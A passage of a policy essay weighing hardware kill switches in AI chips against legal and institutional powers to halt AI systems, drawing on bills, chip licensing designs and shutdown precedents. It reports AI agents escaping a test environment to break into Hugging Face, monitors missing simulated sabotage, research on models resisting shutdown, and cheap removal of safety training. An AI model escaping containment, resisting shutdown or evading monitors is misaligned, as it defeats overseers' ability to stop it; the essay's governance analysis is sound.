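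A firmware licence could be ready much sooner and might cover chips already in use, but it would be less secure. No one has yet shown that any of these designs can resist tampering by a well-resourced owner. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexible guarantees is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

### What chip makers have shipped

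Many of the parts needed for such a stop are already on the market. The H100 checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts, and it can sign reports about itself. Chip companies have also sold products that restrict what the buyer can do with them. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks this was probably harder than licensing would be, because the card had to tell mining from other work. Under the name Intel On Demand, Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer obtains a licence.

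These products serve the manufacturer's commercial interests, and none of them lets a regulator halt an AI chip. Nvidia has opposed any such power. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The company replied the following week that its products contained no kill switches or backdoors, and urged American politicians not to require them, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

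Nvidia has been more willing to help customers monitor their own chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that tracks the performance of chips across a customer's data centres and could indicate which country they are in. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports mandatory location checks, says working prototypes of such checks exist on H100 chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has been less encouraging. In March 2026 it called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.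 This is weak evidence of Nvidia's position, because Foster sponsors the bill that would require tracking and has nothing from the company in writing. His account is consistent with Ansari's judgement that location checks in software need engineering rather than new research.

### What Congress has proposed

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill to make regulators write rules both for locating exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, kept the first idea as a way to detect smuggling, but it does not require a smuggled chip to stop working.

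The stop may not require a change to the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable "chip security mechanisms", including location checks by ping as well as periodic audits at the buyer's premises and certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger without legal training, finds that the committee's version extended the original deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to a year.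 The Commerce Department would also study stronger mechanisms but would no longer have to require them, and they might not take effect until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

For a hardware stop, the bill's scope is a bigger limitation than its deadlines. The committee's text covers chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. If the wholesaler's purchasing model ran on chips in Ohio, the law would not apply to them.

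Congressional leaders have since moved to attach chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The text published on 8 December 2026 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, but this is a legal permit, and the chips would run just as well without it.

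Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. The length of the licences would affect how quickly the system could stop a chip and how often it would interrupt lawful users.

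## The case for an independent stop in the hardware

Supporters of making AI chips depend on an outside authority start from the claim that a rule binds a developer only if someone can halt a breach in time. Legal orders rely on the people who control the AI system, who may be unwilling or unable to stop it, or deceived about whether it needs stopping. Engineers could build into the chip a stop that neither the operator's software nor the AI can alter. Supporters conclude that a body outside the developer must control this stop. They want it for different purposes, so few of them need every part of the argument.

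### Smuggling, emergencies and a general halt

The argument from export enforcement requires the fewest assumptions. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly for stolen or diverted chips, and a government can worry about smuggling without expecting its own companies or their AI systems to disobey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further in its 2025 recommendations to the US government. It wanted continuous licensing for the chips that power a defined category of the most capable models, along with location checks to detect unauthorised use abroad, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

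Others are concerned with emergencies. Petrie gives the example of a leading developer discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A government might then have to stop that kind of work everywhere, including at companies that had broken no rules.

The most ambitious aim is to make a general halt possible. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI development. One would follow a disaster with an emergency shutdown and then worldwide monitoring of compute. Another would stop the production of new AI chips. A third, *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would use hardware to enforce limits on compute. Aguirre argues that competition makes it very hard for any developer to stop alone, so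 governments must stop companies and make agreements with each other to stop themselves. Barnett and colleagues found that all five plans need substantial control over compute, though they describe their own ideas as "relatively nascent".

### Halting a breach in time

Many rules bind people even though no one can stop people from breaking them. A tax office can't stop someone from filing a false return, and most people still pay. Supporters of a hardware stop can answer that the tax office can collect the money later, with interest, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus. That is a good answer for catastrophic harm, but it doesn't cover most AI failures, such as an agent ordering too many supplies.

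Speed is a harder problem for them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, no authority would have known whose licence to withhold. A licence could have stopped the agents earlier only if renewing it had required OpenAI to show that they were still inside their test environment, and OpenAI had not noticed that they had left.

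### The people who carry out the order

A court or minister who wants to halt a model today has to rely on the developer's staff. Developers have commercial reasons to delay, but there is little evidence that they would defy a direct order. Anthropic thought the US government's directive of June 2026 was wrong and still withdrew its two models. However, it had them back on sale worldwide within three weeks, so the episode is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order that threatened its survival.

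*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a remedy for unwillingness that needs no new chips. Someone inside each AI company would have the power to stop a short, published list of actions: starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models, and letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. This person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Participating companies would pay for outside evaluators through a common fund, so that no company paid its own evaluators directly. This might well prevent a reckless release, but the company's engineers would still have to carry out the decision, so it wouldn't help if they refused or had lost control of the system.

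Companies can also become better at stopping their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required staff to pause an agent that triggers an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, much of the inability to stop AI systems revealed by the July incident could have been fixed without changing the chips. Supporters of a hardware stop can reply that a company is free to relax its own procedure when false alarms become expensive.

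Deception is as much a problem for hardware controls as for legal ones. Anthropic uses AI to monitor other AI systems for sabotage. Axios reports that Anthropic tested this monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them. An authority that relied on such monitoring could easily renew the licence of a system it should stop.

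The developer may also deceive the regulator. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and regulators approved the cars based on the results. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which loses income if it can't produce convincing evidence. But if the regulator is convinced by false evidence, the chips keep running. A hardware stop therefore works much better against a developer that refuses to act than against one that has fooled the regulator or been fooled by its own system.

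### Why the chip

Software safeguards inside a model are easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Perez draws on research into AI systems that resist shutdown and concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The chip is an obvious place for such controls, because a large model can't run without one.

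A stop can also be independent of the AI without being in the hardware. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Revoking a password doesn't constrain the operator, who can issue a new one. To stop an unwilling operator, an authority needs something the operator doesn't control. The chip would qualify, but so would the electricity supply or physical access to the data centre. Petrie concedes that direct physical control of data centres is the "most straightforward" method of governing AI compute. Barnett and colleagues similarly see no technological hurdles to controls installed at a data centre, such as switches that cut off its chips or limits on the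 connections between them, but they give mechanisms inside the chips their lowest grade for readiness.

Petrie replies that chips often end up in places with little oversight, because of economic pressure or a government's strategic interests. Nobody can cut the power to a building they can't find, and sending officers into another country's data centre may start a war. This is a strong argument for building a stop into chips that are hidden or out of reach, but a much weaker one for building it into every chip within reach, such as those in Ohio.

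### Raising the cost of evasion

Gomes argues that a control in the chip is worthwhile if it makes evasion substantially more expensive than it is now, when no such control exists. Critics often object that a determined state or company could defeat hardware controls. Gomes replies that this is the wrong standard, since people fit door locks to make burglary harder even though locks don't prevent all burglaries.

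Petrie's design has a similarly limited aim. It is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts the price of an H100 in mid-2025 at around $30,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $300 million. Even if the project spent nothing on buildings or electricity, it would have $700 million left, so unlocking would have to cost more than $70,000 per chip to keep it from using them all. Unlocking a few dozen chips in a laboratory wouldn't matter much.

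The comparison to a lock fits smuggling better than loss of control. Society can tolerate a few burglaries, and perhaps a few thousand smuggled chips. But if a single cluster of unlocked chips could run an AI system that did irreparable damage, making such clusters rarer would reduce the danger without removing it. Whether that is enough depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which falls as developers find more efficient methods.

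Owners who dislike the controls might also avoid the new chips altogether, by keeping older hardware or buying from a country that doesn't require the controls. Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models drives users towards unsupervised channels, and restricting chips could have the same effect. The essay *stopping ai is easier than regulating it* adds that countries could siphon off chips or build a secret factory, and that this is a bigger problem while production continues.

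Gomes accepts that older chips will remain outside the controls for years, and compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer while giving industry time to adapt. Older chips' share of AI compute would shrink as the supply of new chips grew. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI compute would increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had a switch, older chips would provide only a tenth of the world's AI compute two years after the rule took effect. But that tenth would be as much as the whole world had when the rule began, and developers would already have trained the most capable models of the time on less.

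Gomes makes a good case for hardware controls but does not propose a hard stop. His initial rules would require chips to record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved hardware, and report regularly to an authority. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its capabilities but keep running. He chose this partly because strict rules and false alarms could push users towards uncontrolled chips. The door-lock argument therefore supports some control in the hardware, but a complete stop needs further justification.

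### Separate shutdown systems in industry

The best precedent for a hardware stop comes from industries in which a failure can kill many people. An oil refinery has a control system that keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, and a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves. If the control system's pressure sensor sticks, the control system might keep pumping material into an overfull vessel. The safety system's own sensor still detects the rising pressure, and when the pressure passes a fixed limit, the safety system closes a valve that the control system can't reopen. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also puts the plant into its safe state, much as a chip halts when its licence runs out.

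American design rules for nuclear reactors likewise require the protection system to remain effective if part of the control system fails. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction. Feldgoise and colleagues note that emergency shutdown systems are standard equipment in industrial safety. An AI company lacks this protection if it can stop its model only through software that the model might tamper with.

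Separation isn't a complete defence. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. This is a reason to prefer checks wired permanently into a chip over checks that someone can rewrite later, although engineers couldn't correct any mistakes in the permanent ones.

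A bigger difficulty for the analogy is that a plant's own employees, rather than the regulator, normally carry out a shutdown, even when a regulator or court orders it. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who work for the plant. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of a unit order one. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do so. The US environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days, and EU countries must prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

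Industrial practice therefore supports technical independence, but not the claim that an outside body must control the shutdown. Supporters of that claim can point to real differences between refineries and AI. Refinery workers stand next to the danger and have strong reason to shut the plant down, whereas the harm from an AI system may fall on people far from the developer's offices. A chemical reaction also can't work out how its shutdown system operates and plan around it, or copy itself to another plant. These differences may be good reasons to treat AI more strictly than refineries, but refineries provide no precedent for doing so.

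A refinery's safety system also acts on measurements, such as pressure, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI is dangerous. Even good instruments need someone to interpret them. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed several alarms to a familiar, harmless fault, and the gas release killed four workers.

Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge on the track had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. An operating licence applies this rule about missing signals to chips, though the authority still needs some way to judge when it is safe to let a system continue.

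### From useful to necessary

There is wide agreement that AI needs technical controls of some kind. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference with participants from 11 countries, called technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for AI safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that governance requires both technical safeguards and an institution with the authority to compel changes. Someone could accept both statements and still prefer to put the controls in the data centre.

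To show that a stop in the chip is necessary, its supporters have to rule out the other ways of halting a system from outside. That is difficult when the authority knows where the chips are. If an AI company in Ohio defied a court order, officers could enter its data centre and disconnect the power without relying on the company's software or the AI. A switch in the chips might be quicker and might spare other customers in the building, but these advantages don't show that it is necessary.

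Even a worldwide halt might not require an independent stop in the hardware. Barnett and colleagues say that control over compute could come from monitoring data centres, tracking chips or restricting manufacturing. A few dozen advanced factories make most of the relevant chips, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that replacing the supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. However, closing the factories would leave existing chips running. Barnett and colleagues also urge governments to develop hardware mechanisms before they need them, but as one part of a larger set of controls.

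The switch is necessary if a dangerous system is running on chips that the authority can't find or can't reach in time. Those chips must contain the switch, which rules out older hardware and chips a country has made without it. The authority must also learn of the danger while refusing a renewal can still limit the harm, and cutting network connections or closing accounts must be too slow or too weak to contain it. Smuggled chips could meet these conditions once chips with a switch are widely used, but an AI system that had spread to personal computers would not.

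Supporters also argue that a switch in the chips could make the threat of a shutdown more credible, even where a government can already cut a data centre's power. A developer may doubt that any minister would send officers to do that. Letting a licence expire is less dramatic and needs no raid, so the developer may find that threat easier to believe. This is probably the best argument for a switch in chips whose location everyone knows. However, it assumes that a government unwilling to cut the power would be willing to refuse a renewal, although the model's users would lose the same service either way. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would shut a system down and when they would be justified.

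## The case that law and institutions are enough

An AI developer depends on engineers, directors, a bank, customers and usually a firm that houses its servers, and most of the people involved are unwilling to risk jail for it. Those who think law is sufficient argue that a court can act against any of them, so a chief executive's refusal to halt a system matters less than it seems. Regulators also halt dangerous businesses every year without being able to shut off their equipment remotely.

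### Whom a court can reach

Suppose the company in Ohio ignores a federal court's order to stop running a model. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the company, its officers and employees, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively helps the company break it. A cloud firm that kept the servers running would therefore risk contempt too. If a company won't do something a judgment requires, the court can appoint someone else to do it at the company's expense. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order, usually for up to fourteen days, before hearing the other side.

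Courts have stopped software this way even when nobody knew who ran it. In early 2011 Rustock, a network of about a million hijacked computers, was sending billions of spam emails a day. Microsoft sued its unidentified operators on 9 February. On 16 March, US marshals and Microsoft staff seized the servers that controlled the network from hosting firms in seven American cities, and the spam stopped.

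Nobody had to persuade the operators or build anything into the servers. But the preparation took five weeks, and the operation worked because the hijacked computers depended on central instructions. An AI agent that had copied its own weights to other machines might keep running without such instructions.

Some regulators can halt work without a court order. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected area. American slaughterhouses can't sell meat without a federal inspector's mark, so the government can close one by withdrawing its inspectors. A similar rule for AI would probably stop hospitals and banks from buying an unapproved model. It would put much less pressure on a developer that used the model only for its own research, because the developer would have no sales to lose.

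### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European regulators did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March, when new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two flights.

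The FAA then banned the MAX from American airspace and barred American airlines from flying it, though planes already in the air could finish their flights. US law lets the agency issue such an order immediately and without notice if an air safety emergency requires it. An airline or manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it. The ban lasted twenty months and, together with similar bans elsewhere, cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

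The FAA had no way to disable a plane from the ground and didn't need one. Air traffic controllers would have noticed a MAX taking off, and both the airline and its pilots needed FAA licences to work. Only three American airlines flew the aircraft. Southwest had the most, but only 34 in a fleet of roughly 750, so it could comply and stay in business.

An AI company may have no comparable substitute for its main model, and people outside its data centre can't tell what the servers are running. Supporters of a hardware stop could point out that a licence in the chip would deal with the second problem, but inspectors inside the data centre would too.

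The grounding gives less reason for confidence that a regulator will use its power. The FAA had the same authority after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had warned pilots, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, 135 days after the first. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software involved in both crashes.

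A switch in every cockpit would have made no difference during those 135 days, because the FAA thought the planes were safe enough to fly. This supports the view that AI governance needs better evidence and bolder regulators more than new hardware. But an AI regulator might not get the chance the FAA had to learn from a second accident.

### Reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend a reactor's licence with immediate effect if public safety requires it. On 24 March 1987 it learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the owner to shut the plant down. One of the two reactors was already shut down for refuelling, so the owner had to stop only the other. Neither ran again for about two years.

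Such an order is credible because the NRC knows a great deal about the plants. It oversees fewer than a hundred power reactors and keeps full-time inspectors at every site. Operators at the controls need individual licences, and a plant must report a declared emergency within an hour. In extreme cases the law lets the commission enter a plant and run it. Even so, the inspectors missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and the NRC acted only after a tip.

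Bank regulators can go further and replace the management. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's regulator closed it the next day and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, as receiver. By law, a receiver takes over the powers of the bank's directors and officers, and courts generally can't restrain it. The FDIC could now direct the staff, and it offered them 45 days' work at 1.5 times their usual pay. The bank's business reopened the following Monday under FDIC control.

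Taking over an AI company in this way would deal with unwilling managers without any change to the chips. A receiver could tell the engineers to stop the dangerous model, preserve the evidence and keep a safer model running for hospitals that depend on the company. A hardware switch can't do most of that. However, no agency has run a leading AI developer, whereas the FDIC has closed more than 500 banks since the start of 2008 and knows how to run one. Engineers with rare skills might also resign.

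The bank's collapse also shows that supervisors can see a problem without acting on it. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks.

The legal orders themselves were quick. The FAA issued its order three days after the event that prompted it, the NRC after seven days and California's bank regulator after one. A chip with a fourteen-day licence, renewed the day before the danger came to light, would still have been licensed when each order was issued.

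AI meets one of the conditions that made these powers credible, since only a few companies develop the most capable models. It lacks most of the others. American developers don't need a federal licence to train a model, so no authority has a complete list of them by default, and no public inspector is permanently based in their offices. Legislators could change both of these things without hardware controls, but model weights would still be easy to copy. Grounding a plane or closing a reactor stops that machine, while closing an AI company doesn't stop anyone from running a stolen or published copy of its model.

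### The Accord, Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

So far, the White House has preferred a promise to a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of getting problems fixed.

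The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. An outside auditor might notice a dangerous system, but the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He objects to self-policing, not to law, which he thinks can reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

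Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give the government a narrow legal power to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

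Commerce's power would be much weaker than the powers regulators have over planes, reactors and banks. The FAA grounds a plane first and defends the decision in court later, while Commerce would have to win its case before anything stopped. Independent evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which is as long as the FAA took to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped their test environment, but to stop them the government would also have had to show that they threatened damage or injury on the required scale.

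*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes further obstacles. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model running. He also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

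The draft doesn't require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the developer pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators, though he says Anthropic's version has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

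Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws. The company also had reason to want a judge involved, because the government's June 2026 directive had forced it to withdraw two models. That directive is an example of what Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes as enormous power without a coherent legal framework. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the draft protects them so strongly that they would have little reason to fear even a justified order.

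In November, Amodei made a considerably stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

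Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release, under an administrative process defined in advance. Outside evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do. An agency could also hold back a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a limit on compute because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a "license to train" because the government could act even without an imminent risk.

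When a court orders a company to stop, nobody outside the company may know whether it has obeyed. Embedded evaluators would address this serious weakness of ordinary court orders. If a forbidden training run continued overnight, an evaluator could report it in the morning, and a judge could hold the executives in contempt. Supporters of a hardware stop might answer that the run would still have continued overnight, but a chip licence would have cut the run short only if the licence had expired that night.

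These proposals also depend on legislators, who are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his November ideas have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh points out that a bill would still need the president's signature. A law requiring licences in chips would also need that signature, and the chips would then take years to arrive.

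### Those who reject a switch

In September 2026, the UK government rejected a proposed AI "kill switch" that would have been a legal power rather than a mechanism in the chips. Computer Weekly reported that the proposal, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it. Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

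The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch", and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought that one country could not make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

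That is a good reason to doubt that a British order could stop a model running in Ohio, but it hardly shows that law is enough. A stop built into the chips could reach further, because it would go wherever they went. Britain would benefit, however, only if it had a say in renewing licences for chips abroad, and the countries that host most of them have little reason to give it one. The government also overlooks dangerous systems running in British data centres, which it would help to turn off.

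The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, opposes putting any kill switches in American chips. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written during the Biden administration, Castro argues that they would raise chip makers' costs without benefiting customers, and that foreign buyers would fear Washington could shut down their computers. He says American officials have the same worry about Chinese cranes in US ports and Chinese cars on US roads, and would be outraged if another government demanded such a switch. He expects controls on American chips to send business to foreign competitors while China builds its own supply.

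Petrie's security blocks are small, but that answers only part of the objection about cost, since a customer who distrusts Washington won't be reassured by a cheap switch. Splitting the keys among several governments would be a better answer, because the United States could not then shut anyone down alone. Supporters can add that foreign users of American models already depend on Washington, as the June directive made clear. But a foreign company that owns its chips and runs open-weight models doesn't depend on Washington today, and a switch would end that independence. Castro's argument is therefore strong against a switch controlled by one government, but sharing control among several would make it much weaker.

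Castro is less hostile to a narrower device that would stop buyers from linking more than a set number of chips. That would make it harder to assemble a supercomputer from smuggled parts, and no one would have to renew anything. The device could not halt a system already running within the limit.

Nvidia's public objection is mainly about security. In August 2025 the company denied that its chips contained kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 so that officials could decode private calls with a warrant. Within about a year, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to block the government's access and keep the encryption. Researchers who proposed licences on AI chips also warned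 of risks, which Slashdot took to mean that a badly built switch could become a target for criminals.

How much a hacker would gain depends on the design. In Petrie's design, a thief who stole the private key could not use it to turn off a hospital's chips. The thief would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, for example by disabling the authority's servers. The Clipper chip is better evidence that a hardware stop could be unreliable than that it would be dangerous, because Blaze's discovery let users escape official control but gave criminals no control over anyone's phone.

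Nvidia has a financial stake, since it sells the chips and would bear much of the cost of redesigning them and of losing customers who objected. That doesn't make its warning wrong, because a judge can correct a badly drafted order the same day, while engineers can't fix a flaw wired into the chips that quickly.

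## The case for a legal duty to keep AI systems stoppable

A law can require a developer to keep a working off switch without giving anyone else control of it. Refineries, for example, must by law have shutdown systems, which their own staff operate. Under such a law, an AI company would have to be able to halt its model, and would have to halt it if a public authority ordered it to.

This middle position is attractive because it treats the ability to stop a system separately from the willingness to stop it. A company that has never built a way to cut off one group of customers can't improvise one in an emergency, however cooperative it is. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company cut off everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill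 switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which left little time to find another way. A regulator can enforce a duty to prepare when there is no emergency and complying takes some engineering work but doesn't cost the company its main income.

### Which companies the federal bill covers

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. News reports disagree about whom the bill covers. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), a news article on Lieu's website, describes it as applying to AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* ties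 the $500 million to revenue from the model.

The bill's text supports Tom's Hardware's account. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute, at the going US cloud price. It covers a company that runs such a system only if the company also offers it to others, for example through a hosted service, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A company with $100 billion in advertising revenue and $400 million from its AI model would therefore be exempt.

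The wording leaves a gap for new models. A model released in January 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so if each model counts as a separate technology, its developer might have no duty to keep it stoppable until 2028, however dangerous it was. If all the company's large models count together, the duty applies from the day of release. Homeland Security would have to settle such questions, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

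The compute test also depends on prices. If an hour on one AI chip costs $2, a developer reaches the threshold after 50 million chip-hours. If the price halves, the developer can use almost twice as much compute without being covered by the law.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes "structured testing" and covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI could still lose an argument that the bill didn't apply. Roll Call reported that a released GPT model was also involved, and the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But a government shouldn't have to settle what "structured testing"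 means before it can stop 700 agents.

### The duty and the order

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. In writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital could fall back on an earlier model, a shutdown would do less harm, so the threat of one would be more believable.

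A company that failed to maintain these capabilities could be fined up to $2 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an emergency order. Over a year that could reach $730 million, or about 1.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Building the controls would probably cost much less. The bill is weaker against a company that builds them badly. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for an incomplete log, but it could also excuse a company whose shutdown command didn't work.

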